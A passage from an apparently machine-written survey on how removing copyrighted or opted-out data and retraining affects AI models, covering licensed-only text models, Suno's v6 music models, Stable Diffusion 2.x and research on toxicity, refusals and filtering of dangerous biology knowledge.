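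Two small models were trained and then tested in several languages on three benchmarks. MultiBLiMP tests grammar, XStoryCloze tests whether a model can pick the right ending to a short everyday story, and XCOPA tests whether it can pick the likely cause or effect of an event. Random guessing gives a score of 50% on each.

| Model | MultiBLiMP | XStoryCloze | XCOPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias 1.2B | 79.7 | 52.6 | 54.1 |
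| Gemma 3 1B | 79.9 | 59.4 | 59.3 |
| XGLM 1.7B | 71.0 | 56.9 | 57.4 |
| OLMo 1B | 69.9 | 51.7 | 51.8 |

Pleias 1.2B matched Google's Gemma 3 on grammar but was barely better than guessing on stories. OLMo did no better on stories, although its data includes a lot of unlicensed web text. But OLMo was trained mostly on English text, so its low multilingual scores are weak evidence about the effect of licensing. Langlais and colleagues describe the Pleias models as comparable to others of their size, which is fair for grammar but overstates their performance on the other two tests.

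The collection by Langlais and colleagues is also open in a looser sense than the Common Pile. It includes licensed scientific papers found through the catalogue OpenAlex and transcripts from YouTube Commons. Kandpal and colleagues used neither source because they did not trust the licence information. People sometimes repost a work under a licence they had no right to grant, so a developer that switches to an "open" collection may reintroduce some disputed text.

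### Adding instructions and worked reasoning

Licensed collections contain few worked solutions to mathematical problems. *MixtureVitae* (Nguyen, May and colleagues, 2025) tries to fill this gap with a collection of 211 billion tokens. It combines permissively licensed and public-domain text with a large amount of instruction and reasoning data. AI models wrote much of this data, and the researchers used only permissively licensed models and permissively licensed or public-domain source material to produce it.

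Models with 1.7 billion parameters were trained on 300 billion tokens from each collection, using the same settings. GSM8K is a set of arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren.

| Collection | GSM8K | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| MixtureVitae | 53 | 38 | 32 |
| Comma's mix | 6 | 22 | 13 |
| Common Corpus | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| DCLM (unlicensed web) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Nemotron-CC-HQ (unlicensed web) | 3 | 0 | 2 |

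The gains in mathematics came almost entirely from the added instruction and mathematics data. When Nguyen and colleagues trained on 100 billion tokens without those portions, the GSM8K score fell from 47% to 3% and the MBPP score from 34% to 14%. When they left out the web portion instead, the GSM8K score fell only to 41%.

The collection includes the training questions for GSM8K, so its model had trained on problems similar to those in the test, unlike the others. The researchers looked for leaked test questions and report that the scores held up when they removed the overlaps. Even so, a developer could add the same exercises to an unlicensed collection, so while the result shows that a licensed-only model can learn to solve such problems, it doesn't establish that licensed text is as good as the web for teaching reasoning.

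Models trained on MixtureVitae had a higher average score on ten broader tests than models trained on the other permissive collections. They came close to the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM models late in training, though the Nemotron-CC-HQ and DCLM models had the highest averages. MixtureVitae did no better than Comma's mix on HellaSwag, PIQA, Winogrande and OpenBookQA, and both trailed the unlicensed collections on all four. The added reasoning data evidently didn't supply the everyday knowledge that the unlicensed collections provide.

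The added exercises may also be a problem for developers who retrain after a legal removal, because the models that wrote them may have trained on unlicensed text. A permissive licence on a model does not show that its training data was licensed. Kandpal and colleagues left out model-written text for this reason. MixtureVitae also contains some government web pages without an explicit licence, so it is not strictly limited to licensed material. Its builders justify including these pages as fair use.

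### Licensed-only models of 2026

Several newer models are trained on text whose copyright has expired. In April 2026, Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford released talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens of English text published before 1931. Willison (2026) notes in *Introducing talkie* that all of this text is out of copyright in the United States.

talkie-lm's developers also built an unusually good comparison model, *talkie-web-13b-base*, which has the same architecture and was trained on the same number of tokens, but from FineWeb. They report in *Introducing talkie* that the model trained on old text performs worse than the FineWeb model. The comparison covers language understanding, numeracy and knowledge, both with and without questions that would make no sense to a reader in 1930.

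In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a similar model, TypewriterLM, on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913, almost all from digitised books. They tested it alongside talkie and two models trained on modern text.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 | 43.3 | 27.9 | 36.1 |
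| talkie | 13 | 55.8 | 35.6 | 49.8 |
| GPT-2 XL (2019) | 1.55 | 50.8 | 28.2 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3-4B (2025) | 4 | 77.4 | 51.6 | 65.9 |

Although talkie is more than eight times the size of GPT-2 XL, it scored only one point higher on HellaSwag. Its leads in school science were larger, at five and seven points.

Training on old text can also be an advantage. *Chronologic* (2026) tests how well models represent the past. When the researchers measured the probability each model gave to the right answer, talkie's base model came first in every category. Models trained mostly on recent text sometimes did worse than chance because they gave modern wording a higher probability. But when the models wrote answers to knowledge questions, the chat version of talkie got only 22.6% right, compared with 25.5% for Qwen2.5 7B, a smaller model trained on modern text, and 98.2% for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash.

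Restricting the dates did not work perfectly either. Luo and colleagues report that talkie can name the US president of 1936, so some later text must have got into its training data. They found that scans of old books often contain modern library stamps, catalogue entries and web addresses, and they wrote rules to delete these from their own collection. A developer who removes documents by date or source could miss disputed material in the same way.

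Licensed text is scarcer in languages other than English. *The German Commons* (Gienapp, 2025) gathers 154.56 billion tokens of openly licensed German from 41 sources. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues, 2026) includes 36 billion tokens of Dutch that no other training collection contains, along with 207 billion tokens of English and 232 billion of code. For Dutch to make up a quarter of a one-trillion-token training run, the model would have to read those 36 billion tokens about seven times. By Muennighoff and colleagues' formula, that much repetition would reduce the text's value by only about 15%. The narrow range of subjects in licensed Dutch text could do more harm than the repetition.

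### Keeping risky text outside the weights

*SILO Language Models* (2024) describes a system that avoids some of these losses by letting a model trained only on licensed or public-domain text search other text. Sewon Min, Suchin Gururangan and colleagues trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on their Open License Corpus of 228 billion tokens. They put copyrighted books, news and other risky text in a separate store, which the model searches only when it is in use. A developer can honour an opt-out by deleting the document from the store, without retraining the model.

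The most successful version of the store holds short stretches of text, each with the word that came next. As the model processes a new passage, the system finds the stored stretches that most resemble it and counts which words followed them. It then mixes the two predictions:

p(next word) = λ · p_model(next word) + (1 − λ) · p_store(next word)

λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to the model's own prediction. Deleting a document changes p_store immediately but does not affect p_model.

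The researchers compared how well SILO and Pythia, a model of similar size trained on the mostly unlicensed Pile, predicted new text of various kinds. Without a store of text to retrieve from, SILO was competitive on kinds of text its training data covered well, such as court decisions and code, but did much worse on news, recent books, emails and product reviews. Adding a store of text similar to the test material closed about 90% of the gap on these unfamiliar kinds.

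This is direct evidence that losses fall mainly where licensed coverage is thin. But better prediction of the next word does not guarantee better reasoning or answers, and searching the store slows the system down. The method also depends on the developer being allowed to keep and search the risky text, so a settlement that requires the destruction of the files would empty the store as well. SILO's training data was not entirely clean either, because it included Hacker News conversations, which have no open licence, as Kandpal and colleagues point out.

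*Anchored Decoding* (2026) describes a method that uses a licensed-only model, TinyComma, as a safe reference for a stronger model trained on riskier data. TinyComma has 1.8 billion parameters and was trained on the Common Pile. At each word, the system limits how far the stronger model's prediction can differ from TinyComma's. In the paper's tests, TinyComma was the best open model of its size, but it trailed both the 7-billion-parameter Comma models and the models trained on riskier data. Like an output filter, this method leaves the influence of the disputed text in the stronger model's weights.

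### Code and images

Permissive licences are common in software, which makes code one of the easier cases. The BigCode project trained StarCoder, a code model released in 2023, on The Stack, a collection limited to repositories with permissive licences. For *The Stack* (2022), Denis Kocetkov and colleagues tested how the licence filter affects performance by training two models with 350 million parameters on Python code, after removing near-duplicates. The model trained on code under any licence solved about 17% of the HumanEval problems on the first attempt, and the one trained only on permissively licensed code solved about 13%. The permissive files are a subset of the full collection, so the difference reflects both less code and a narrower selection. Nguyen and colleagues warn that the filter works on whole repositories, which can contain individual files under other terms.

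Aaron Gokaslan, A. Feder Cooper and colleagues trained the CommonCanvas image models on about 70 million Creative Commons photographs, under 3% of the number used to train Stable Diffusion 2, a widely used image generator. *CommonCanvas* (2023) reports that human judges rated the largest model about as highly as Stable Diffusion 2. Most of the photographs had no usable captions, so the team used another AI model, trained partly on unlicensed web images, to write them. The result suggests that a much smaller image collection can be enough for general quality. It is weaker evidence about particular subjects that the licensed photographs seldom show, such as a film character or a living artist's style.

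### Strengths and weaknesses that recur

The next table gives Comma's results as differences from Llama 1 and then from Llama 2. The last column shows whether other licensed-only models follow the same pattern.

| Ability | Comma against Llama 1 and 2 | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Exam knowledge (MMLU) | +7.6, +4.0 | Comma's mix slightly ahead of FineWeb under equal training |
| Programming (HumanEval) | +16.6, +18.1 | MixtureVitae strong; permissive-only code four points behind code under any licence |
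| Word problems (GSM8K) | Not tested | Comma's mix 6%, Common Corpus 2%, MixtureVitae 53% |
| Grammar | Not tested | Pleias 1.2B level with Gemma 3 |
| Motives and reactions (Social IQA) | +0.5, +1.5 | Comma's mix within a point of FineWeb |
| Everyday scenes (HellaSwag) | −13.6, −11.8 | Every licensed collection well behind FineWeb |
| Practical physical tasks (PIQA) | −6.4, −4.2 | Every licensed collection well behind FineWeb |
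| Short stories (XStoryCloze) | Not tested | Pleias 1.2B seven points behind Gemma 3 |

The models' strengths depend largely on what the developers chose to include in the training data. Comma's training data includes many research papers and programs, and MixtureVitae includes word problems. The weaknesses on HellaSwag and PIQA are harder to avoid, since they appear in models trained on every licensed collection and persist under equal training.

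### Whether missing forums and everyday prose explain the losses

Kandpal and colleagues suspect that the Common Pile lacks the kind of text that helps models learn common sense. They cite research showing that scores on HellaSwag, a common-sense benchmark, depend most on pages such as personal blogs, tutorials, and writing about hobbies and sports, and their collection has few such pages.

Stack Exchange, discussions on the code-sharing site GitHub and chat logs from users of the Ubuntu operating system made up a fifth of Comma's training mix, so a lack of web forums can't be the whole explanation. But most of these conversations are about technology, so the mix may still lack forums about cooking, pets or home repairs.

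Comma scored slightly higher than both Llama models on Social IQA's questions about motives, which suggests that its training data doesn't lack everyday prose in general. The exercises in that data don't seem to explain the score, since the small model trained without them did no worse on the test. Comma's losses are concentrated in questions about what people physically do and in what order.

Many HellaSwag questions come from wikiHow, a site of step-by-step guides, and PIQA's question writers took ideas from a website of do-it-yourself projects. WikiHow's licence forbids commercial use, so the Common Pile's rules exclude it. Comma may therefore score lower on these tests partly because it is less familiar with this style of writing, and a user who asks how to fix a tap might notice a smaller difference than the scores suggest.

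With equal training, the amount of ordinary web text in a collection explains the PIQA scores better than the HellaSwag scores. On PIQA, the two collections made up of web pages came first, followed by the Pile, which mixes web pages with other sources, and then the licensed collections. On HellaSwag, Comma's mix beat the Pile by four points, although the paper's text says the opposite. OSCAR, which is lightly filtered web pages, was only 0.9 points ahead of Comma's mix, while FineWeb was 8.3 ahead. Evidently, how a developer filters web text matters as well as how much of it they use.

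Old books don't seem to be a good substitute for web text. They contain plenty of stories about daily life, yet on HellaSwag talkie barely beat GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model trained on web pages that Reddit users recommended. Some of talkie's difficulty must come from modern objects and vocabulary that don't appear in pre-1931 prose.

MixtureVitae includes web pages, but they come mainly from company filings, government sites and openly licensed sites. That may be why it scored no higher than Comma's mix on the two tests. Adding equal amounts of blogs, practical guides and non-technical forum posts to Comma's mix, one kind at a time, would show which of them raises the scores, but nobody appears to have run this experiment.

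## Commercial systems rebuilt on different data

Unlike those licensed-only models, Suno's latest models replaced a product that people were already using. Suno sells a service that turns a written description into a finished song with vocals. In September 2026 it withdrew all its older models in favour of new ones trained on different music. Listeners seem to like the new flagship at least as much as its predecessor, but this doesn't show that the change of data was harmless, because Suno changed its methods at the same time.

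### The settlement and the new models

Warner Music, Universal and Sony sued Suno in June 2024 over the recordings it had trained on. In a court filing that year, Suno said it had trained on "tens of millions" of recordings, presumably including some that the three companies own (Ingham, 2026, *Where's V6?*). Warner settled on 25 November 2025, but Universal and Sony are still suing. The press release about the settlement, quoted in Music Business Worldwide's *Warner Music Group strikes 'landmark' deal with Suno*, said that Suno would launch "new, more advanced and licensed models" in 2026 and then deprecate its current ones. Deprecating a model means withdrawing it from use, not necessarily destroying its weights.

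Suno launched three models on 9 September 2026: the flagship v6, the free v6-mini, and v6-wild, which is meant to be less predictable. In Music Business Worldwide's *Suno launches v6 AI music models* (2026), Jack Brody, Suno's chief product officer, says the company trained v6 "entirely from scratch" on different data than earlier models. The new data includes music that Warner selected from its own catalogue, but nothing from Universal or Sony. At launch, Suno was still adding music from the label BMG and from Believe, a distributor for independent artists, according to Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG*.

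Suno also used user preferences. It generates two versions of every song and looks for signs of which one the user likes better. The company says it trained v6 on these signals, not on audio that users had uploaded. But before the launch, the old models generated the songs that users were choosing between, so the old models' training data may have had some indirect influence on v6, even though Suno didn't start from the old weights.

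### Suno's explanation for the improvement

In *Introducing v6*, Suno's chief executive, Shulman (2026), calls the new models "our best yet" and says v6 delivers polished music in every genre and style. When Music Business Worldwide asked how v6 could be better without Universal's and Sony's recordings, Brody replied that much of the improvement in these models comes from research, model design and tuning on users' preferences rather than from the training data.

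Brody may well be right, but better methods can hide a loss of data. Roughly,

change in quality = gain from new methods − loss from different data

Suppose new methods would have raised a score by 10 points on the old recordings, but changing the recordings lowers it by 6. The new model then scores 4 points higher than the old one, and the company can truthfully call it an improvement. The same 4 points could also come from methods that added 4 and a data change that had no effect. Comparing the two products therefore gives only the net change, not the loss from changing the data.

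### Listening tests that include both generations

The most useful evidence comes from *YuE2* (2026), which introduces an open music generator of the same name. Raters with conservatory training or a background in audio AI research compared YuE2's songs with songs from five Suno models on the same 192 prompts, without knowing which system had made each song. In one set of comparisons, YuE2's song was the better of two attempts, judged by lyric errors. In the other, it was the best of eight, judged mainly by an automatic musicality score.

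The table gives the percentage of judgments that favoured Suno, with ties split equally. SongBench is an automatic measure of song quality. The last column is the percentage of speech sounds in the lyrics that a speech recogniser transcribed wrongly.

| Suno model | Overall, against best of 2 | Overall, against best of 8 | Vocals, against best of 2 | Vocals, against best of 8 | SongBench | Lyric errors (%) |
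|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v4.5 | 44.4 | 36.6 | 42.5 | 39.1 | 6.70 | 5.8 |
| v5 | 54.2 | 49.8 | 57.4 | 50.9 | 6.87 | 8.1 |
| v5.5 | 52.9 | 55.8 | 57.7 | 55.7 | 6.72 | 6.0 |
| v6 | 60.0 | 63.9 | 59.5 | 57.9 | 6.56 | 7.6 |
| v6-wild | 48.8 | 52.5 | 49.5 | 49.8 | 6.42 | 7.5 |

In comparisons with YuE2, v6 did 7 to 8 points better overall than v5.5, the model it replaced. It also did better on all five narrower criteria, including musicality and accompaniment, though its gain on vocals was only about 2 points. Each comparison used roughly 210 judgments, and the confidence intervals for v5.5 and v6 overlap, so the improvement is likely but not certain. The researchers did not compare v5.5 and v6 directly.

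The automatic measures are less favourable. On SongBench, v6 scores below all three older models. But v6 also scores below YuE2's best-of-eight songs, although the expert listeners clearly preferred v6. The researchers had partly used SongBench to select those YuE2 songs, which inflates their scores. They treat the listening tests as their main evidence, which seems right.

A regression is more plausible in the lyrics. The recogniser made more errors on v6 than on v5.5, even though the researchers ran it four times on each v6 song and kept the best result, which they don't report doing for the older Suno models. But v5 had the highest error rate of all, so error rates among models from before the settlement vary by as much as the supposed loss.

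The results for v6-wild give Brody's argument some support. Listeners preferred v6 to YuE2 about 11 points more often than they preferred v6-wild to YuE2, a larger gap than the one between v5.5 and v6. If Suno trained v6 and v6-wild on much the same music, its tuning choices matter to listeners at least as much as everything that changed between v5.5 and v6. In that case, an overall preference score is a poor way to detect that recordings are missing from the training data.

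### Genres and languages

If rarity matters in music as it does in text, the losses should be in styles that the licensing partners seldom record. Warner's catalogue has plenty of mainstream pop but may have very little of a regional dance style released by small local labels. A scraped collection of tens of millions of recordings probably had more. Believe's independent artists could fill some of these gaps as Suno adds their music. Before the launch, one user quoted by Ingham feared being creatively neutered and another planned to cancel, but both were worried about a weaker model in general.

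As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published comparison of Suno's old and new models by genre or language. The YuE2 prompts cover 15 groups of genres, which leaves about 14 judgments per group in each comparison. The margin of error for each group is therefore around 26 percentage points either way, so even a severe loss in one genre could go unnoticed. The prompts are split almost evenly between Chinese and English, which would be enough to detect a large drop in the quality of Chinese songs, but they don't cover other languages such as Norwegian or Yoruba.

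The largest listener ranking, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Music-Vocal v1.1*, also can't show whether v6 is weaker than v5.5, because it includes no earlier Suno model. The ranking is based on blind votes, and v6 came first in early November with a rating of 1144. Mureka V9, a rival, had 1063, so v6 should win about 61% of votes against it. Artificial Analysis' *Instrumental Leaderboard*, an older ranking, has v5.5 six points behind the same rival. Together, the two lists don't establish a large improvement, because one covers songs with vocals, the other covers instrumental music, and different people voted. Artificial Analysis' *Music Generation Benchmarking Methodology* describes separate ratings for genres such as jazz and hip-hop, which could show where v6 is weak compared with its rivals, but not whether it is weaker than v5.5.

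*Qwen-Music Technical Report* (2026) provides a partial record of the old models by genre. In blind tests from before the launch, professional raters preferred Qwen-Music to Suno v5 in 55.4% of pairs and to v5.5 in 50.3%, with separate ratings within each genre. Someone with access to the same version of Qwen-Music could repeat the test against v6, using the same prompts and similar raters. This would allow an indirect comparison of the old and new Suno models within each genre.

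### What disappeared with the old models

Suno has retired every model before v6, according to its *v6 FAQ*. Old songs stay in users' libraries, but new versions of them must be made with v6, and custom models that users built on v5.5 now run on v6. The company offers users who prefer the older models a tutorial on getting similar results from v6.

The saved songs are a poor substitute for the old models because people tend to keep the songs they like. If a user runs the prompt for a favourite from 2025 through v6 once, they are comparing the best of perhaps twenty old attempts with a single new one. A fair test needs prompts chosen in advance and the same number of attempts from each model, with the failures included. Since September, outsiders have been able to run only the v6 half of that test.

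If a musician notices in December that v6 sings Portuguese fado badly, they also can't ask v5.5 for fado to compare. Unless someone saved a good v5.5 sample before the launch, nobody outside Suno can find out whether this is a regression or an old weakness. The YuE2 comparison was possible only because the researchers had songs from the old models, and its conclusions are limited to the 192 prompts they chose.

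Changes to the product also make the model harder to audit. Suno now has a Variety slider that rewrites the user's style description, so identical requests may reach the model in different words. This rewriting might make songs sound more varied even if the model's own range had narrowed. And if Suno retrains v6 as more licensed music arrives, test results from September may not apply to the v6 that people use in December.

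Keeping v5.5 online would show whether users lost anything, but not whether the cause was the recordings, the design of the model or the tuning.

### Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1

Outsiders can learn a lot when the previous model stays available, as an older case shows. In November 2022 Stability AI released version 2.0 of Stable Diffusion, its free image generator, with changes that no court or settlement had required. Users soon complained that the new version drew people badly and responded weakly to the names of celebrities and artists, such as the fantasy painter Greg Rutkowski, whose name had been popular in prompts.

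Many of them blamed the training images. Stability had filtered these more strictly for adult content, discarding any image that a classifier gave more than a 0.1 probability of being unsafe. But it had also replaced the text encoder, which converts a prompt into numbers that steer the image. Version 1 used CLIP, which OpenAI had trained on 400 million image-caption pairs that it never released. Version 2.0 used OpenCLIP, which was trained on a public collection.

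Version 2.1 followed about two weeks later and partly separated the two changes. Stability kept the new encoder but raised the threshold to 0.98 and trained version 2.0 further on the larger set of images.

| Version | Text encoder | Images discarded above | People | Artists' names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | OpenAI's CLIP | No comparable filter | Better than 2.0 | Strong effect |
| 2.0 | OpenCLIP | 0.1 | Weak | Weak effect |
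| 2.1 | OpenCLIP | 0.98 | Better than 2.0 | Still weaker than in version 1 |

Pictures of people improved while the encoder stayed the same, so the strict filter was probably responsible for much of that loss. Stability said the filter had removed many harmless pictures of people. Some of the improvement may have come from the extra training.

The new encoder is the more likely reason that artists' names had less effect in prompts. Emad Mostaque, then Stability's chief executive, said the company had not singled out artists for removal, and loosening the filter did not fully restore the names' effect. For celebrities, the filter and the encoder are both plausible causes, since the filter removed photographs of people and the encoder had to recognise their names. Determining which was responsible would have required a fourth model that combined the old encoder with the strict filter, and Stability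 didn't release one.

Replacing the encoder may also have amounted to a loss of data. OpenAI's CLIP had learned from 400 million captioned images to associate artists' names with the look of their work, and version 1 of Stable Diffusion used CLIP as its encoder. When Stability replaced CLIP, it lost the benefit of those images, which had never been in its own collection. An auditor who listed only the images removed from Stable Diffusion's training set would have missed this loss. The same applies to any retrained model that uses another trained model as a component.

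Because version 1 was free to download, users did not have to rely on Stability's account. They could test any new suspicion by giving both versions the same prompt. Those who preferred version 1 kept using it.

### Records to keep before a model is retired

The most useful thing a company can keep is the old model, under seal if it can't stay on sale. A settlement can allow for this, as Anthropic's does by exempting evidence from the files the company must destroy. Suno's old weights may also survive, because Universal and Sony are suing over the models' training and litigants generally have to preserve relevant evidence. Preserving the weights for a lawsuit would not give independent researchers access to them. If a company has deleted its models, as Clarifai says it did, auditors have to rely on other records.

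The next best thing is a large set of outputs, made before the retirement date from prompts that cover many genres and languages. The developer should save every attempt and its settings. *MIRA* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how such a set can give more than an overall score. The study tested Suno models from v4 to v6 on the same 100 requests, breaking each request into separate requirements such as style, instruments, rhythm and mood. An AI model that listens to music then judged whether each song met each requirement. When music experts rated one clip as meeting its requirements better than another, the model favoured the same clip in about 80% of cases. But 100 requests are too few for rare styles, and songs that reproduce protected works may be unlawful to keep without the owners' consent.

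An auditor can't separate the effect of the data from that of the methods using outputs alone, so the developer should also keep the old training code and an inventory of the old recordings by genre, language and owner. The auditor could then use the inventory to find which styles had lost most of their recordings and examine those first.

If Suno has kept the code for v5.5, it could run a proper control by training the old design on the licensed recordings. Unlike training the new design on the old recordings, this would not repeat the conduct that led to the lawsuits. The difference between that model and v5.5 would be a direct estimate of what was lost by changing the data. Suno has not announced such a model, but if it built one, it could compare the results with saved v5.5 songs even if the old weights are gone.

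## Effects on safety behaviour

The tests of Suno's models measured how much listeners liked the songs. A developer that retrains a chatbot also needs to know whether it still refuses dangerous requests, avoids abusive language and treats groups of people fairly. Research on copyright and opt-out removals offers little evidence about this, because the experiments mostly measured knowledge and skills. Two results come closest, though neither concerns refusals or harmful advice. Fan and colleagues' model did worse on deliberately misleading claims without data from the opted-out sites, and the Mímir model with publishers' material scored 2.5 points lower for fairness and truthfulness than the one without.

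Most of the relevant evidence comes from experiments that changed training data for reasons other than legal removal. They suggest three ways a legal removal could change a model's safety. The model could lose text that helps it recognise harm. The remaining or replacement text could express different attitudes, for example because it is older. The developer also has to repeat post-training on new weights, and the same training may affect them differently.

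### Removing whole sources from the Pile

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) ran the experiment most like a legal removal in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the Pile, a collection of text from 22 sources, and nine more models on versions of the Pile that each left out one group of sources. The books group includes Books3, the pirated collection that Jia and Nagaraj studied, but also novels old enough to be out of copyright.

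The researchers tested whether a model could recognise toxic text by fine-tuning it on labelled examples of hateful and offensive language and having it classify new ones. They measured how much toxic text it produced by giving it prompts likely to provoke abuse and rating its continuations with Perspective API, an automatic toxicity classifier. The table shows percentage changes from the model trained on all the data.

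| Source removed | Share of text left (%) | Recognising toxic text | Producing toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 93.1 | −1.3 | −6.2 |
| Pages that Reddit users recommended | 93.1 | −1.5 | −5.2 |
| Common Crawl | 73.1 | −1.9 | −2.1 |
| Academic papers | 87.1 | 0.0 | −1.2 |
| Legal documents | 91.0 | −0.4 | +0.8 |
| Wikipedia | 97.9 | −0.4 | +4.2 |

Without books, the model produced less toxic text but was slightly worse at recognising it, and it scored 2.7% lower on question answering. Books had more profanity and sexual content than any other group of training data. Wikipedia had half the average amount of profanity, so removing it left a higher proportion of profanity in the remaining data. Opt-outs could have a similar effect, since news outlets rated high for factual reporting block crawlers far more often than those rated low.

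These changes are small, and the team trained only one model for each condition. Most of the 6.2% improvement without books comes from prompts about gender, race and religion, where the score fell from 4.6 to 4.0, each with a margin of error of 0.7 or 0.8. The explanation based on rough and clean text also fails in another of the team's experiments. When they kept only web pages that resembled Wikipedia and books, the model produced more toxic text.

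None of these models was an assistant, so the results say nothing about whether a chatbot would refuse to help with a crime.

### Learning to recognise harm

Longpre and colleagues also removed toxic text. They scored the documents in C4 with Perspective API, discarded those above a threshold and trained a new model on the rest. Discarding the most toxic 14% reduced the model's toxic output by 24% and its recognition of toxic text by 1.6%. Discarding 39% reduced toxic output by 52% and recognition by 5.2%, and the score on the hardest recognition test fell from 84.2 to 75.6.

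The smaller amount of text can't fully explain the losses in recognition. When the researchers discarded the least toxic 8% instead, recognition improved by 1.4%, though toxic output rose by 16%. The losses also remained after the researchers fine-tuned every model on the labelled examples, so a developer can't assume that a little extra training will restore this ability.

An assistant has to recognise abuse to avoid it, so a model that has read very little abuse may be harder to correct. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this with one-billion-parameter models in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They kept the amount of C4 text constant and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive language, up to 25% of the total. They then tried several ways of making each model less toxic. Lower scores in the table mean less toxic output.

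| Correction | Toxigen, no 4chan | Toxigen, 10% 4chan | Real Toxicity Prompts, no 4chan | Real Toxicity Prompts, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Training on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| Training on preferences between answers | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |

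Before any correction, the model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the model trained without it. After each kind of correction, it was less toxic. One of these corrections, steering, shifts the network's activations away from the pattern associated with toxicity as the model generates text.

Li and colleagues explain the result by how a network stores concepts. Each concept corresponds roughly to a direction in the network's internal space, and because there are more concepts than dimensions, the directions overlap. The researchers measured the overlap of concept i as

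E(i) = the largest value of |v(i) · v(j)| over all other concepts j

where v(i) and v(j) are directions of length 1. A value of 0 means that the concept is separate from all the others, and 1 means that it shares its direction with another. In very small networks trained on artificial sequences, a rare concept overlapped heavily with others, and the overlap fell as the researchers added more examples of it. If the direction for toxicity overlaps with, say, the one for medical vocabulary, pushing a model away from insults also disturbs its answers about anatomy. With more toxic text, the two should be easier to separate.

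This is good evidence about abusive language but weaker evidence about dangerous requests. The team also attacked the models with 200 prompts designed to make them give harmful answers. With strong steering, the attacks succeeded 46% of the time against the model trained without 4chan and 38.5% against the model trained with it, a gap small enough to be due to chance. A publisher's withdrawal also wouldn't resemble the loss of 4chan. A developer that lost a large collection of crime novels would lose many threats and manipulative conversations, but also much ordinary prose.

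Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, studied dangerous requests more directly. They rated web pages from 0 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful) and trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different selections of those pages. All the models then received safety training, followed by training on school mathematics. The model trained only on pages rated 0 complied with 43.8% of harmful requests, compared with 38.8% for the model trained on unfiltered text.

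The researchers think the first model had seen too little unsafe material to learn how to respond to it. The selection also left a narrower range of text, which may account for part of the difference. Safety text that the team wrote had a much larger effect than the filter. Adding rewritten versions of moderately harmful pages, with explanations of the risks, reduced compliance to 33.6%. Adding dialogues in which an assistant refuses brought it down to 25.1%, and lessons about why certain acts are wrong reduced it to 20.0%. So if a legal removal did weaken a model's ability to recognise harm, the developer could probably compensate without recovering the original documents.

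*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) argues that clean data alone would not make a model safe, because the model can combine harmless things it has learned into unsafe behaviour. The paper proposes inserting short reflections about safety into the pretraining text at regular intervals.

### Dangerous facts

Removing text can also make a model safer. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents about biology that could help someone make a weapon. Their stricter filter discarded every document containing at least two terms from a list, 8.4% of those in the main training stage. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens with and without the filter.

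The usual multiple-choice test of such knowledge is easy to game, since always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. The researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and built a second version in which the model never sees the options together, on which the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering hardly changed general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension. The filtered models also resisted attempts to restore the missing knowledge with up to 300 million tokens of further training on related papers.

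This seems to conflict with the finding that models trained only on safe pages complied more often. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the filters remove different things. A precise scientific fact appears in few documents, so removing them keeps a model from learning it. A tendency such as rudeness, or willingness to help with a crime, requires no precise knowledge and can develop from many kinds of text. They present this as a hypothesis, but it fits the results from all three teams.

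The study implies that removing a publisher's virology journals for legal reasons could make a model less able to help with a dangerous experiment without making it more likely to refuse. The loss of ability would probably be smaller than in the study, because other publishers' virology papers would remain in the training data.

A model can also make up for missing knowledge by looking it up. The filtered models answered well when the researchers gave them a paper's abstract that contained the answer. A retrained assistant that can search the web may therefore be as dangerous on this subject as the old one, or more dangerous if its refusals have become weaker.

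### Older text and its attitudes

Developers who lose recent books may replace them with out-of-copyright books, which reflect the attitudes of their time. The evidence that models pick up these attitudes is mostly anecdotal. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained only on Polish text from before 1918. When the researchers gave two of them a period phrase meaning "The Jewish question in Galicia", both continued it as a newspaper column. The smaller model produced the stereotype of a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness, and the larger one invented population figures that contradicted each other. After a neutral opening about news from Warsaw, the larger model wrote a birth notice that mentioned no ethnic group. These examples show that a leading prompt can bring out the prejudice, but they don't show how often a user would encounter it.

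*Token Weighting for Long-Range Language Modeling* (2025) describes a closer parallel to a legal removal, because copyright limited its training data to novels published before 1919. According to its ethics statement, the model inherits the biases of those books, but the statement includes no measurement of them.

Modern post-training probably weakens these attitudes. Luo and colleagues built the instruction examples for their historical model, TypewriterLM, from historical documents because ordinary examples would have introduced modern information and perspectives. A developer of a commercial assistant would welcome that modern influence.

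Fine-tuning may not be enough to make up for removed pretraining data. Longpre and colleagues trained models on web text collected up to 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022, then fine-tuned them on tasks from particular years. Even after fine-tuning on examples from the right period, models scored about 0.4 points lower for each year of mismatch between their pretraining text and the task. The tasks involved things like classifying news articles and tweets, not prejudice, so the result shows only that the age of pretraining text can have a lasting effect.

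The risk also depends on how much of the training text is old. If a developer replaces 2% of a modern collection with Victorian novels, the model still learns mostly from modern prose. The risk is greater for a licensed-only model whose training collection has as much public-domain text as Common Corpus.

### Text about AI

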